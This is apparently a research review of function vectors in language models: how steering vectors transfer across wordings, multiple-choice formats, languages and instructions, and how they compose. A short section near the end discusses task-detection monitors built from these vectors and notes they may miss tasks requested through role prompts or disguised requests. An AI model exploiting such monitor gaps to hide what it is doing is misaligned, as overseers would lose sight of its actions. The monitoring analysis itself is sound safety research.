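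Pooling the tasks therefore put one group of points at high cosine and near-zero accuracy, and another at lower cosine and moderate accuracy. A line through both groups slopes downward even though it doesn't describe the trend within either group, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Within single tasks, the correlations were −0.152, −0.099 and +0.253. Of the 438 combinations with a cosine above 0.80 and accuracy below 40%, only 10 came from the antonym task. With 12 tasks, the pooled correlation in base Llama was +0.013.

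Nadaf first took the uppercase failure as a sign that a single direction can't encode operations on characters. The larger study contradicted this in the same model, where the wording "The uppercase version of X is" scored 90% with its own vector, while "X in uppercase is" scored 0%.

### Which tasks fail, and what the model could already do

The vector fails most clearly at reversing the letters of a word. Even on the source wording, it reaches 2.8% in base Llama and stays below 10% in base Gemma and both versions of Mistral. The vector for rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment never exceeds 20% in any model.

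Scores on the hypernym task, which asks for the broader category a word belongs to (such as "animal" for "dog"), depend heavily on the model. The vector scores 8.5% in base Llama and 90.2% in base Gemma. With five examples in the prompt instead, Llama scores 9% and Gemma 92%, so in each model the vector does about as well as the examples it came from.

Nadaf concludes that vectors redirect abilities the model already has and don't teach new ones, partly because tasks with higher accuracy without a vector also tend to have higher accuracy with one (r = 0.73 to 0.87 over the 12 tasks). Some of that correlation is expected anyway, because steering starts from the unsteered accuracy. The hypernym comparison is more convincing, although Llama's low average includes a score of 40% on "hypernym(X) =", which suggests the model has some of the ability but seldom shows it in the other wordings.

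The conclusion is also incomplete, because a model may have an ability that its vector doesn't capture. Instruction-tuned Llama reverses 47% of words when given five examples, but only 18.5% with the vector. Base Llama capitalizes 86% of words with examples and 41.3% with the vector. But base Gemma does better with the vector, naming an object's color 52.2% of the time, compared with 12% after five examples. Gemma can't have learned the colors of objects from the vector, so accuracy with five examples is an imperfect measure of what a model knows.

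### Steering without a readable answer

To see what the vectors carry, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies a model's final decoder to its intermediate states. Nadaf counted a task as decodable in a model if, at some layer, the correct answer was among the ten most likely tokens for more than 10% of queries. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering passed its own 10% threshold but decoding did not, while the opposite occurred in only three. In base Llama, the best country–capital vector gave 88% accuracy, but the capital could be decoded for at most 5.6% of queries.

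The vectors decoded to fragments such as "deo" and "aday", even for past tenses, where steering accuracy was above 90% in some models. In Llama, they worked best in layers 2 to 8, but answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. Both findings fit Todd and colleagues' evidence that such vectors trigger later computation. A more flexible decoder, a small neural network trained on the states, recovered answers in five of the ten cases.

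The 82-point gap for capitals is harder to interpret. The decoder read states from runs without a vector, in which Llama seldom named the capital. Reading the steered runs raised the figure only to 7.8%. This is odd, because at the last layer the decoder gives the model's actual next-token prediction, so if steering produces the right capital 88% of the time, the decoder should find it there. A likely explanation is that the capital often comes after the first generated token, or that the test checked for the wrong form of the token. The result is good evidence that decoding a vector is a poor way to check whether it works, but weaker evidence that the answer is absent from the model's states.

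### Prompts that already ask for the task

All 96 wordings name their task. When an antonym vector moves from "antonym(X) =" to "The opposite of X is", the new prompt already asks for an antonym, so the vector doesn't have to supply that information. It may only help the model answer immediately with a single word.

Base Mistral gives the expected antonym for 2% of queries without a vector and 74.0% with one. The prompt requests an antonym in both cases, so the low accuracy without a vector is very unlikely to come from a failure to specify the task. A useful control would be to add a past-tense vector to the antonym prompts. If that also raised antonym accuracy, much of the gain would come from the vector making Mistral more likely to answer in general.

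Searching for the best settings also raises the scores. Nadaf tried eight strengths, from 0.5 to 5, at each of 16 layers in Llama, then searched more finely around the best strength and reported the highest accuracy. That is at least 128 attempts, compared with one for the model without a vector. Someone using the vector on a new wording would have to choose a strength and layer beforehand and should expect somewhat lower accuracy. Steering lowered a task's average accuracy in at most 1% of cases, which is unsurprising because the search always included a low strength at a layer where the vector did no harm. The comparison between same and other wordings is fairer, because both benefit from the search.

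Prompts that ask for a different task are a harder test. Todd and colleagues' antonym vector still produced antonyms after "a synonym for", and Hendel and colleagues' vectors mostly overrode examples of another task. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) describes a similar test in which programming prompts explicitly requested one language or library while the vector pushed toward another. The vector often competed with the request or overrode it, most reliably for common choices such as Python and NumPy and less so for rarer ones such as Seaborn. The effect was more moderate in Llama-3.1-8B than in the strongest of the three models.

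Nadaf's prompts include both antonyms and synonyms, so they would allow the same test across wordings. If an antonym vector from "antonym(X) =" produced antonyms after "A synonym for X is", the vector would have to carry the task itself, because the new prompt specifies a different one.

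## Moving a vector to multiple-choice questions and other languages

Nadaf's eight wordings for a task all lead to the same kind of answer, usually a single word right after the prompt. In a multiple-choice question, the model has to compare several options and reply with a letter. Opielka and colleagues tested whether function vectors still work on multiple-choice questions and in other languages. They wrote prompts for seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tenses and plurals.

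Each of the seven relations had 50 prompts in each of three formats, for a total of 1,050. Two formats were open-ended, one in English and one in French, with five question-and-answer pairs before the query. The third was multiple-choice in English, with three worked examples such as "spherical" with the options "(a) unconstitutional (b) flat (c) demand (d) healthy" and the response "(b)". The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Some further tests used Spanish.

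Opielka and colleagues ranked attention heads by causal indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues did, but averaged the effect over all three formats. They computed a function vector for each prompt. In Llama 70B, these vectors grouped by format instead of by relation. An antonym vector from open-ended prompts was nearly orthogonal to one from multiple-choice prompts, while vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90. These comparisons treat English and French open-ended prompts as one type, so they show a difference between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts but provide little evidence about the effect of language.

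The 0.90 seems to include pairs of vectors for different relations, such as antonyms and plurals. These vectors can still encode different tasks, since a large shared part is enough to give a high cosine.

To test whether multiple-choice prompts simply involve extra heads that mask a shared antonym signal, Opielka and colleagues compared the top ten heads for each format in Llama 70B. Three heads appeared in all three lists, but vectors built from only these heads were still nearly orthogonal between the two types of question. Within the multiple-choice prompts, though, these vectors did group by relation. Opielka and colleagues therefore suggest writing a function vector as a(f, φ), which depends on the format φ as well as the task f. They also cite evidence that instructions and examples lead to different vectors for the same task.

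### Choosing heads by similarity

To find heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format, they used representational similarity analysis. This method comes from neuroscience, and *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had already applied it to attention heads. It gives each head a score in four steps:

1. Run the model on all 1,050 prompts and record the head's output at the last token of each.
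2. Compute the cosine similarity of these outputs for every pair of prompts, which gives 550,725 numbers.
3. Make a second list with a 1 for each pair that shares a relation, whatever its format, and a 0 for every other pair.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists. This correlation uses only the order of the values, so it is high if pairs with the same relation tend to be more similar than other pairs.

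A head scores high if it gives similar outputs on an English antonym prompt and a multiple-choice antonym prompt, but a different output on an English plural prompt. A head that responds only to the layout scores low. About two thirds of the pairs that share a relation come from two different formats, so recognizing antonyms in only one format adds little to a head's score.

A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. It is built like a function vector except for the choice of heads. The scoring doesn't change anything in the model, so a high score doesn't show that the model uses the head's output to answer.

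The top heads in the two rankings are almost entirely different, although heads from both are most common in similar layers. The table shows how many heads are near the top of both rankings.

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The separation is less clean further down the rankings. In Llama 70B, the two top-100 sets share six heads, while two random sets of 100 from the model's 5,120 heads would share about two. Concept vectors also keep some information about format. Their mean cosine similarity within a question type is 0.55 in Llama 70B, well below the 0.90 for function vectors but far from zero.

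### Three antonym vectors and the word "salty"

For the steering test, Opielka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts. Each has three examples of one relation, then two of English-to-French translation, then a query. Without a vector, models tend to translate the query. They added a vector for the first relation at the last token and measured how much this raised the probability of that relation's answer.

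When the earlier relation is antonyms and the query is "salty", Llama 70B assigns a probability of 49% to "sa", the first token of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, after adding antonym vectors from each format.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
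| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the first pieces of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". So the French function vector carries both the antonym relation and the language of its source prompts. The multiple-choice function vector makes the model start a bracketed answer in a prompt that offers no options, and none of the five tokens it promotes most is an antonym. The bracket is slightly puzzling because the paper's sample multiple-choice prompt already ends with one, so the next token should be a letter.

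Over 100 prompts per relation, function vectors from open-ended English gave the largest gains. Those from French and multiple-choice prompts often lost much of their effect, and the multiple-choice ones did worse. Concept vectors gave smaller gains, but these more often stayed positive across source formats. The antonym example probably makes both kinds of vector look a little better than they are, because the researchers used antonym prompts to choose the strength and number of heads for each model.

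In the two larger models, function vectors from French prompts clearly raised the probability of French translations, while in the smaller models the effect was negligible. Vectors from Spanish prompts produced almost the same bias toward French, even though the test prompts contained no Spanish. These vectors may therefore carry a general signal to answer in a foreign language, with the two translation examples in the prompt determining which language.

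Opielka and colleagues also used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to compare the model's full next-token predictions after steering with vectors from different formats. Concept vectors had lower divergence in all four models. But this measure favors weak vectors, because two vectors that do nothing leave the predictions identical, giving a divergence of zero. The "salty" example is better evidence of consistency because all three concept vectors have a large effect there.

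### Concept vectors cannot start a task

Concept vectors have almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. The ambiguous prompts already contain three antonym pairs, so the vector only has to strengthen one of the two tasks in the prompt, whereas a bare "clean →" contains no task to strengthen. A concept vector therefore can't replace the examples, which is what function vectors were designed to do. It is more useful when the prompt contains examples and the model is following the wrong ones.

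In a Spanish test, the prompt gave three pairs of Spanish antonyms and two Spanish-to-English translations, followed by "vivo" ("alive"). Concept vectors from English prompts steered the model toward the Spanish antonym, "muerto", rather than an English word. The vector strengthened the antonym task without changing the output language, which came from the prompt. For both kinds of vector, the gains were smaller than in the English test.

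Concept heads may look unimportant only because the causal ranking pastes in outputs from prompts in the same format, which could favor heads tied to that format. Opielka and colleagues checked this in Llama 70B by pasting a head's average output from prompts in one format into a scrambled prompt in another.

| Output taken from | Pasted into | Largest effect of any head | Function vector heads in the top 5 |
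|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 | 4 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

None of the top five concept heads appeared in any of these lists. The last two rows are weak evidence about which heads matter, because no head had much effect there. They are also the only test of moving an output into multiple-choice prompts, since the steering experiments all went from multiple-choice prompts to open-ended ones.

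The second row is the most surprising because a head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct English word by 0.23, even though the function vectors for the two formats are nearly orthogonal. The model did not produce a bracket this time, probably because the scrambled prompt still shows that answers are plain words and pasting replaces one head's output at its normal size. The steering test added the outputs of five heads at ten times their normal size, which may have given the format signal much more influence on the answer.

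The same group later found a larger role for concept heads. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) had 17 models complete abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B, and removed heads in order of their scores. Removing concept heads lowered accuracy by up to 20.7 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. Removing function vector heads lowered it by up to 42.6 points more than removing random heads.

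These results are compatible with the patching results, because patching tests whether one head's output can restore a broken task, while removal tests whether the model can do without a group of heads. But the 20.7-point loss came after removing 19.5% of all heads, or about 1,000 in Llama 70B, so it is weak evidence about the five that form a concept vector in that model. The random heads also weren't matched to the concept heads by layer, so part of the loss might come from which layers the concept heads are in.

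### Why a new wording does less harm than a new format

Nadaf's vectors lost little accuracy when moved between wordings. "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =" both require an English word next, so a vector that encodes both the task and the form of the answer can work equally well in either. Multiple-choice prompts instead require a letter, and French prompts require a French word. The bracket and the French antonyms in the "salty" example are consistent with function vectors encoding the form of the answer as well as the task.

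One control by Opielka and colleagues limits this explanation. They wrote multiple-choice prompts that the model answers with the word itself, such as "flat", instead of a letter, and the function vectors for these prompts still grouped by format. The vectors may also encode the operation of picking a word from four visible options, which is different from recalling one. The control only compared the vectors with each other. Steering with them would show whether they make "sweet" or something else more likely.

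Nadaf found that the angle between two vectors barely predicts transfer, so the evidence against transfer between formats comes from the steering results rather than from the vectors being nearly orthogonal. Nadaf also cites earlier work that found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all caused the same behavior.

The two studies also differ in ways unrelated to format. Nadaf's prompts name the task, and each of Nadaf's results uses the best strength and layer. The ambiguous prompts end with examples of a competing task, which makes any loss of strength easier to see. Nadaf also used mean-difference vectors instead of sums of head outputs. Steering with Nadaf's vectors on the ambiguous prompts would help show which of these differences matters.

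Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for a part of the model's state that stays the same when the prompt format changes. They rewrote prompts in symbolic, question-and-answer and natural-language formats and compared the states at a late layer of Llama-3-8B. The mean cosine similarity between formats was 0.89 for the full 4,096-dimensional state and 0.98 within a 73-dimensional subspace. In another experiment, the model scored 40.0% on prompts with inconsistent examples. Replacing only the part of the state in this subspace with the same part from a clean prompt raised accuracy to 60.5%, compared with 66.0% on clean prompts.

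The 73 dimensions may contain the answer itself rather than the shared task that function vectors fail to isolate. The layer is close to the output (layer 30 of 32 in the main experiments), and the method picks directions that vary with the correct answer's token. Since the clean prompt has the same query, copying its answer would also restore accuracy, even without a shared task representation. The experiment also doesn't test a change like the one to multiple choice, because all three formats end in an ordinary word.

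### From one language to another

In translation, the language of the answer is part of the task, so one might expect a function vector to work for only one language. But the French, German and Spanish translation vectors from Laiyk and colleagues also favored translations into other languages. The researchers tested each vector on 120 English words with ten target languages: the vectors' own three plus Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. The models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya. Their score is a change in rank:

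Δrank = rank of the correct translation without the vector − rank with the vector

A positive score means the correct translation rose in the model's ranking of next tokens. In Llama, the average over the three vectors was positive for all ten languages, and the gains were largest in the middle layers. The words with the largest gains often came from several languages at once. For "spoon" in Gemma, they were Russian "ложка", Portuguese "colher", Spanish "cuchara" and French "cuillère".

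Rank is a lenient measure because a translation that moves from 1,000th place to 50th scores 950, even though the model still won't write it. Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese had the largest gains, partly because their translations started much lower on the list. The scores therefore don't show that a French vector can make a model translate into Hindi.

The overlap between heads explains some of this. Depending on the model, six to eight of the top ten heads were the same for all three language pairs. Laiyk and colleagues also removed the vector's direction from the residual stream:

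h ← h − (h·u)u, where u = v/|v|

Correct translations then fell in the ranking for other target languages as well as the source language. Accuracy on 11 general benchmarks changed by at most 3 percentage points. Three of the benchmarks were knowledge tests in German, Spanish and French, so the direction seems to matter much more for translating into these languages than for understanding them.

With whole sentences, the lack of a fixed target language becomes a practical problem. Laiyk and colleagues added the vector while Llama processed 150 English sentences, accepted output in any language, and used GPT-4o to identify the language. Many translations kept the meaning, but their quality was lower and more variable than when they asked Llama for a translation. This kind of result would occur if the vector combined the separate language and meaning heads that Lasnier and colleagues found,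 but the language part was too weak.

A vector can also move between languages while the answers stay in English. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had the model label sentences in five languages with English words such as "anger", "fear" or "joy". Their hardest zero-shot prompts left out the instruction and listed colors and countries next to the emotions. On one of these, Qwen3-8B labeled the sentence "My heart dropped and I just replied 'No.'" as "yellow" without a function vector and as "fear" with one.

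The table shows Qwen's macro-F1 scores on these prompts. Macro-F1 penalizes both missed labels and false alarms for each emotion, then averages over the emotions, with a maximum of 100.

| Language of the sentences | No vector | English vector | Vector from the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| German | 0.5 | 38.2 | 35.6 |
| Chinese | 0.0 | 41.4 | 42.2 |
| Spanish | 8.0 | 51.8 | 54.0 |
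| Russian | 1.8 | 58.9 | 64.6 |

In most languages, the English vector does nearly as well as the language's own vector, and in German it does slightly better. Vectors from the five languages have cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 with each other in Qwen, and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Xue and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared representation that doesn't depend on language.

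A simpler explanation is that the source prompts differed very little. Only the sentences were in another language, while the headings, the list of emotions and the example answers stayed in English. In GPT-J, function vector heads attend mostly to the example answers. If the same is true in Qwen, a vector from Chinese sentences comes largely from English words like "fear" and "joy", so it would resemble one from English sentences.

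The vector may also do little more than make the model pick an emotion instead of a color, a choice the altered prompts leave open. The gains on ordinary prompts are some evidence against this, because those prompts explain the task and the English vector still raised the German score from 16.9 to 44.1. Repeating the experiment with answers in each sentence's own language would show whether the vectors still transfer when the form of the answer changes too.

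## Vectors taken from instructions and from examples

The function vectors described so far all came from prompts with worked examples. A prompt can also describe the task in words. "Map a country to its capital city" should make a model answer "Cairo" to "Egypt" just as a list of country–capital pairs does. If both prompts produced the same vector, that would be good evidence that the model represents the task independently of how a user presents it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this by extracting function vectors from both kinds of prompt.

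### Building an uninformative instruction

Todd and colleagues' method ranks attention heads by causal effect, which requires a prompt that lacks the task. When the prompt consists of examples, shuffling their answers removes the task. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with other text of similar length and similar probability under the model, taken from three sources. The table shows replacements for the antonym instruction "Create an opposing term".

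| Replacement | How they chose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Each token about as probable as the one it replaces | "cabbage" followed by a fragment of code |
| Wikipedia text | The opening words of a passage | "The adult cattle egret" |
| Another task's instruction | An instruction written for a different dataset | "Change to past state" |

"Change to past state" still gives the model a task, while the egret text doesn't. A head that signals only that there is a task should therefore score higher against the egret text than against the past-tense instruction. The top heads differed only a little between the three replacements, and Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores, so their vectors may mix a general signal to do a task with a signal for the particular task.

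Some of the borrowed instructions also partly described the original task. One replacement for an English–Spanish instruction asked for a German translation. Laiyk and colleagues found that translation vectors carry over between target languages, so this prompt probably kept part of the task and made the translation heads look less important.

Davidson and colleagues used a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, to generate the real instructions. They gave it examples of a task and prompted it to infer the task and write ten instructions. They repeated this 20 times for short instructions and 20 times for longer ones, then kept the five instructions that gave each model the highest accuracy.

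They used 50 of Todd and colleagues' datasets. In nearly half of these, the model has to pick one word from a list. They dropped six others because the written instructions often didn't specify the allowed labels. The 12 models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters. They built each vector from 20 attention heads and added it about a third of the way through the model's layers.

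### How well instruction vectors work

Adding an instruction vector to a bare query raised average accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. This surprised Davidson and colleagues, who had thought the many ways of phrasing a task might spread the signal over too many heads. The table shows the models' performance without a vector for comparison.

| Model | Bare query | Five best instructions | Ten shuffled examples | Ten correct examples |
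|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15% | 71% | 15% | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11% | 83% | 19% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 77% | 20% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 18% | 85% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17% | 82% | 17% | 73% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 15% | 84% | 16% | 77% |

The vectors recover only part of what the written instructions achieve. One reason may be that a vector at one layer misses information stored at other layers. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, saved the state at the last token of an instruction in OLMo 2 models and pasted it into a prompt where a filler token replaced the instruction. Pasting the states from two layers usually helped more than the sum of the gains from pasting each alone. Their main measure, the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank, exaggerates this because moving from second place to first counts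 far more than moving from tenth to ninth. But they found the same pattern in the model's raw output scores, which don't have this problem.

Base Llama-3.1-8B was the clearest failure, partly because of the choice of layer. Davidson and colleagues added every vector at layer 11 in the 8B models, but this model's instruction vectors worked best at layer 15.

Instruction vectors also did poorly on prompts with shuffled examples, where vectors from examples do well. Vectors from examples lost accuracy on bare queries too, but the drop was smaller. This comparison is slightly unfair because the heads for the example vectors were chosen because they most improve results on shuffled prompts. The heads for the instruction vectors were ranked on prompts with irrelevant text before the query, which neither test matches exactly.

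### Mostly different heads

In both 3B models, 7 of the top 20 heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for examples. In both Llama 3.1 8B models, 4 were. Two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance, but most of the top heads are specific to one way of presenting the task.

The instruction heads also have weaker effects. In these four models, the top 20 heads for examples have an average causal effect 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as that of the top 20 for instructions. Models therefore seem to use more heads to identify a task from instructions, and each head contributes less. A ranking of many weak heads is also less certain, since small differences determine which ones reach the top 20.

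Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Causal Head Gating*. They multiplied the output of every head in Llama 3 models by a number between 0 and 1, and trained these numbers to show which heads a task needs. This let them suppress either instruction following or learning from examples without disrupting the other. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that prompting methods with similar accuracy work by changing a model's representations in different ways.

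Nam and colleagues also found that, on grammar tasks, about 70% of heads helped in at least one of ten training runs, but no more than 1.5% helped in all ten. A model can evidently do the same task with different sets of heads, so two lists of heads with little overlap don't by themselves prove that two mechanisms exist.

Davidson and colleagues also mixed the two methods, using one kind of prompt to choose the heads and the other kind to compute those heads' average outputs. These mixed vectors did worse than vectors made with a single kind of prompt. Instruction heads with outputs from example prompts usually did better than example heads with outputs from instruction prompts. They conclude that the heads that matter for instructions also play a minor role in learning from examples, while the heads for examples are less useful for instructions. They support this with the heads' average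 causal effects, shown here for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Heads chosen with | Effect on example prompts | Effect on instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

The instruction heads have a larger effect on example prompts (0.0037) than the example heads have on instruction prompts (0.0019). But each set was chosen for its effect on one kind of prompt, and the example heads have a larger effect on their own kind (0.0147) than the instruction heads have on theirs (0.0067). Davidson and colleagues point out that the median effect over all heads is higher on instruction prompts, but it is close to zero for both kinds of prompt, so it is weak evidence about the top heads. The instruction heads have 25% of the example heads' effect on example prompts, while the example heads have 28% of the instruction heads' effect on instruction prompts.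 In the other three models, this comparison favors the example heads more clearly, with 50% against 21% in base Llama-3.2-3B. The effects therefore don't support the claimed asymmetry. The accuracy results do, but the advantage of the better mixed vectors may come from stronger outputs on example prompts rather than from the choice of heads.

### Adding both vectors, or one vector twice

If the two vectors carry different information about a task, adding both should work better than adding either one alone. Davidson and colleagues added both at the same layer, and this worked better than either vector alone in three of the four main models. The exception was base Llama-3.1-8B, where the layer was again a poor choice for the model. The vectors didn't seem to interfere with each other, although they were extracted separately. In a search over pairs of layers, three of the four models did best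 with both vectors at the same layer.

This looks like evidence that instructions and examples supply complementary information. But adding a second vector also makes the total change to the model's state larger, and a larger change might help whatever it contains. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice:

both vectors: h ← h + v(examples) + v(instructions)

one vector twice: h ← h + 2·v(examples), or h ← h + 2·v(instructions)

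In some models and tests, doubling one vector worked about as well as adding both, and occasionally better, so at least part of the benefit of adding both must come from the size of the change. Doubling did worse against the combination when the researchers used the best layer for each model. It also matched the combination less often when they tested vectors on the kind of prompt the vectors were not taken from. These results suggest that the two vectors carry some different information, but Davidson and colleagues leave open how much.

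The doubled vector used as a control also differs in length from the sum. If the two original vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of c, their sum is √(2 + 2c) times as long as either one. That is about 1.4 times when c = 0, whereas the doubled vector is always 2 times as long. A fairer test would try a range of strengths for each vector and for the sum, then compare their best results. If the sum still did better, its direction would have to be the reason.

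Luo, Darrell and Bar found a clearer benefit from combining the two sources in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024), which studies models that process both images and text. Across six tasks in one such model, Idefics2, a task vector from an instruction worked about as well as one from five examples, and combining the two improved on the five-example vector by 18%. They suggest that the instruction defines the task in general terms while the examples clarify the output format. Their method replaces the model's state instead of adding to it, so the gain is less likely to come from a stronger intervention than it would be with added vectors. The result shows that the two sources can complement each other, but not whether the model processes them through the same heads.

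### Steering a base model with its post-trained version's vectors

Instruction vectors work much better in post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, than in base models. In the OLMo 2 family, accuracy with instruction vectors rose after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and again after training on preferences between pairs of answers. A final stage of reinforcement learning changed accuracy little. Vectors taken from examples worked in all four versions, including the base model.

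Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from examples is more basic to language models, while following instructions requires post-training. But without vectors, base OLMo-2-7B gets 82% accuracy with its five best instructions and only 73% with ten correct examples, so it can follow simple instructions before post-training. Post-training seems to affect how well 20 heads capture the instruction more than it affects whether the model can use it.

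The researchers then took instruction vectors from post-trained models and added them to the corresponding base models. In three base models, the vectors brought accuracy on bare queries close to what they achieved in the post-trained versions. The base Llama 3.2 models gained almost no accuracy or lost a little. The three successes show that the later layers of a base model can already carry out a task when given the right vector.

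Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues had also moved vectors between models in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024). They used a simpler vector, the difference between activations with and without an instruction, for requirements such as output format, length or the inclusion of a certain word. Neither method replaces post-training, since Davidson and colleagues took their vectors from a post-trained version of the model they were steering.

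### Monitoring a task with one vector

To detect what task a model is doing before it answers, a developer could store a function vector for the task and raise an alert whenever the model's state aligned with it. Davidson and colleagues warn that such a monitor may not work for every way of presenting a task. If its vector came from examples, it might miss the same task when a user requests it with an instruction. They expect similar trouble with role prompts, disguised requests and prompts that mix several forms. Opielka and colleagues found different vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice questions, which is consistent with this warning.

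Davidson and colleagues didn't build a monitor, so their work doesn't show how often one would fail. Different heads can write similar vectors into the residual stream, and a monitor that reads the residual stream wouldn't depend on which heads wrote them. The researchers compared the two kinds of prompt only for heads that appeared in both top-20 lists, and the outputs of those heads became more similar in later layers. They acknowledge that a common representation may exist that their method didn't find.

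It also matters where in the prompt a monitor reads the model's states. Function vectors are taken from the last token, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues found usable information about the task at the end of the instruction, before the query. For "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'.", the first full stop seemed to matter more than the second. A linear classifier trained on these earlier states was over 98% accurate at identifying which of eight tasks an instruction described, even though each task had 200 phrasings. This is encouraging for monitoring instructions, but the test included no prompts with examples.

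Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, did find heads that respond to both instructions and examples. They applied the model's final decoder to each head's output and looked for words that describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head in layer 16 decodes to "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list of country–capital pairs that never mentions the word. On average, 73% of the heads identified this way for a task were the same for instructions and examples. These heads were mostly different from the function vector heads, so both studies can be right.

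The 73% depends on a lenient definition, under which a head counts if one of its ten most likely words matches a list of task words on at least 10% of prompts. In an instruction prompt, the head may also just be copying a word such as "city" from the text. Yang and colleagues got better evidence from a causal test, in which they scaled up the heads' average outputs and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, naming the currency, did not.

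These heads might also show when a model has picked up the wrong task. After a list of products and their makers that included "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model named the next product's country instead of its maker. The heads for naming the maker were weaker than on a clear list, and the heads for naming the country were stronger. But across 17 tasks, pasting in these heads' outputs recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, so for some tasks a monitor that read only these heads would miss most of what determines the answer.

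## Adding vectors to build a compound task

Davidson and colleagues added two vectors for the same task, one from instructions and one from examples. If the two vectors are for different tasks, the model could respond to their sum in two ways. Suppose the query is "clean" and the vectors are for antonyms and English-to-French translation. The model could blend the tasks, making both "dirty" and "propre" (French for "clean") more likely. Or it could chain them, applying one task to the result of the other, and answer "sale" (French for "dirty"). A compound task requires chaining, but many experiments with combined vectors test only blending.

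### The capital of the last country in a list

Todd and colleagues tested composition on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". For this list, First-Copy gives "Italy", Last-Copy gives "France", First-Capital gives "Rome" and Last-Capital gives "Paris". They extracted function vectors for the first three tasks and combined them to get a vector for the fourth:

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

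Subtracting First-Copy from Last-Copy should give the change from choosing the first item in a list to choosing the last. Adding that difference to First-Capital should then give Last-Capital, the task of naming the last item's capital. If this works perfectly, the four vectors form the corners of a parallelogram.

To see when it works perfectly, write v(s, t) for the vector of a task that selects item s and applies transformation t. Suppose every such vector splits into a part p(s) for the selection and a part q(t) for the transformation. Then:

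v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)
= p(last) + q(copy) + p(first) + q(capital) − p(first) − q(copy)
= p(last) + q(capital)
= v(last, capital)

The split fails if the vector also has a part that depends on the particular combination of selection and transformation. The sum then differs from the true vector by the interaction term:

I = v(last, capital) − v(last, copy) − v(first, capital) + v(first, copy)

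The formula is exact only if I = 0. A sum can still work otherwise, because some parts of a vector don't affect the answer.

Subtracting First-Copy also keeps the vector at a sensible size. Function vectors for different tasks probably share a part c, such as a tendency to answer with one word. Adding two task vectors c + f and c + g gives 2c + f + g, which doubles the shared part. Averaging them gives c + f/2 + g/2, which halves the parts specific to each task. Subtracting a third vector equal to c from the sum gives c + f + g, and First-Copy serves as that third vector here.

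### Results for eight tasks

The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on eight tasks that transform the last item of a list. Both vectors are tested on prompts that contain a list but no examples. Unlike most of Todd and colleagues' results, these scores include queries that the model gets wrong even with ten examples.

| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Summed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
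| Capitalize first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Country–capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product–company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Capitalize | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Singular–plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Present–past | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English–French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

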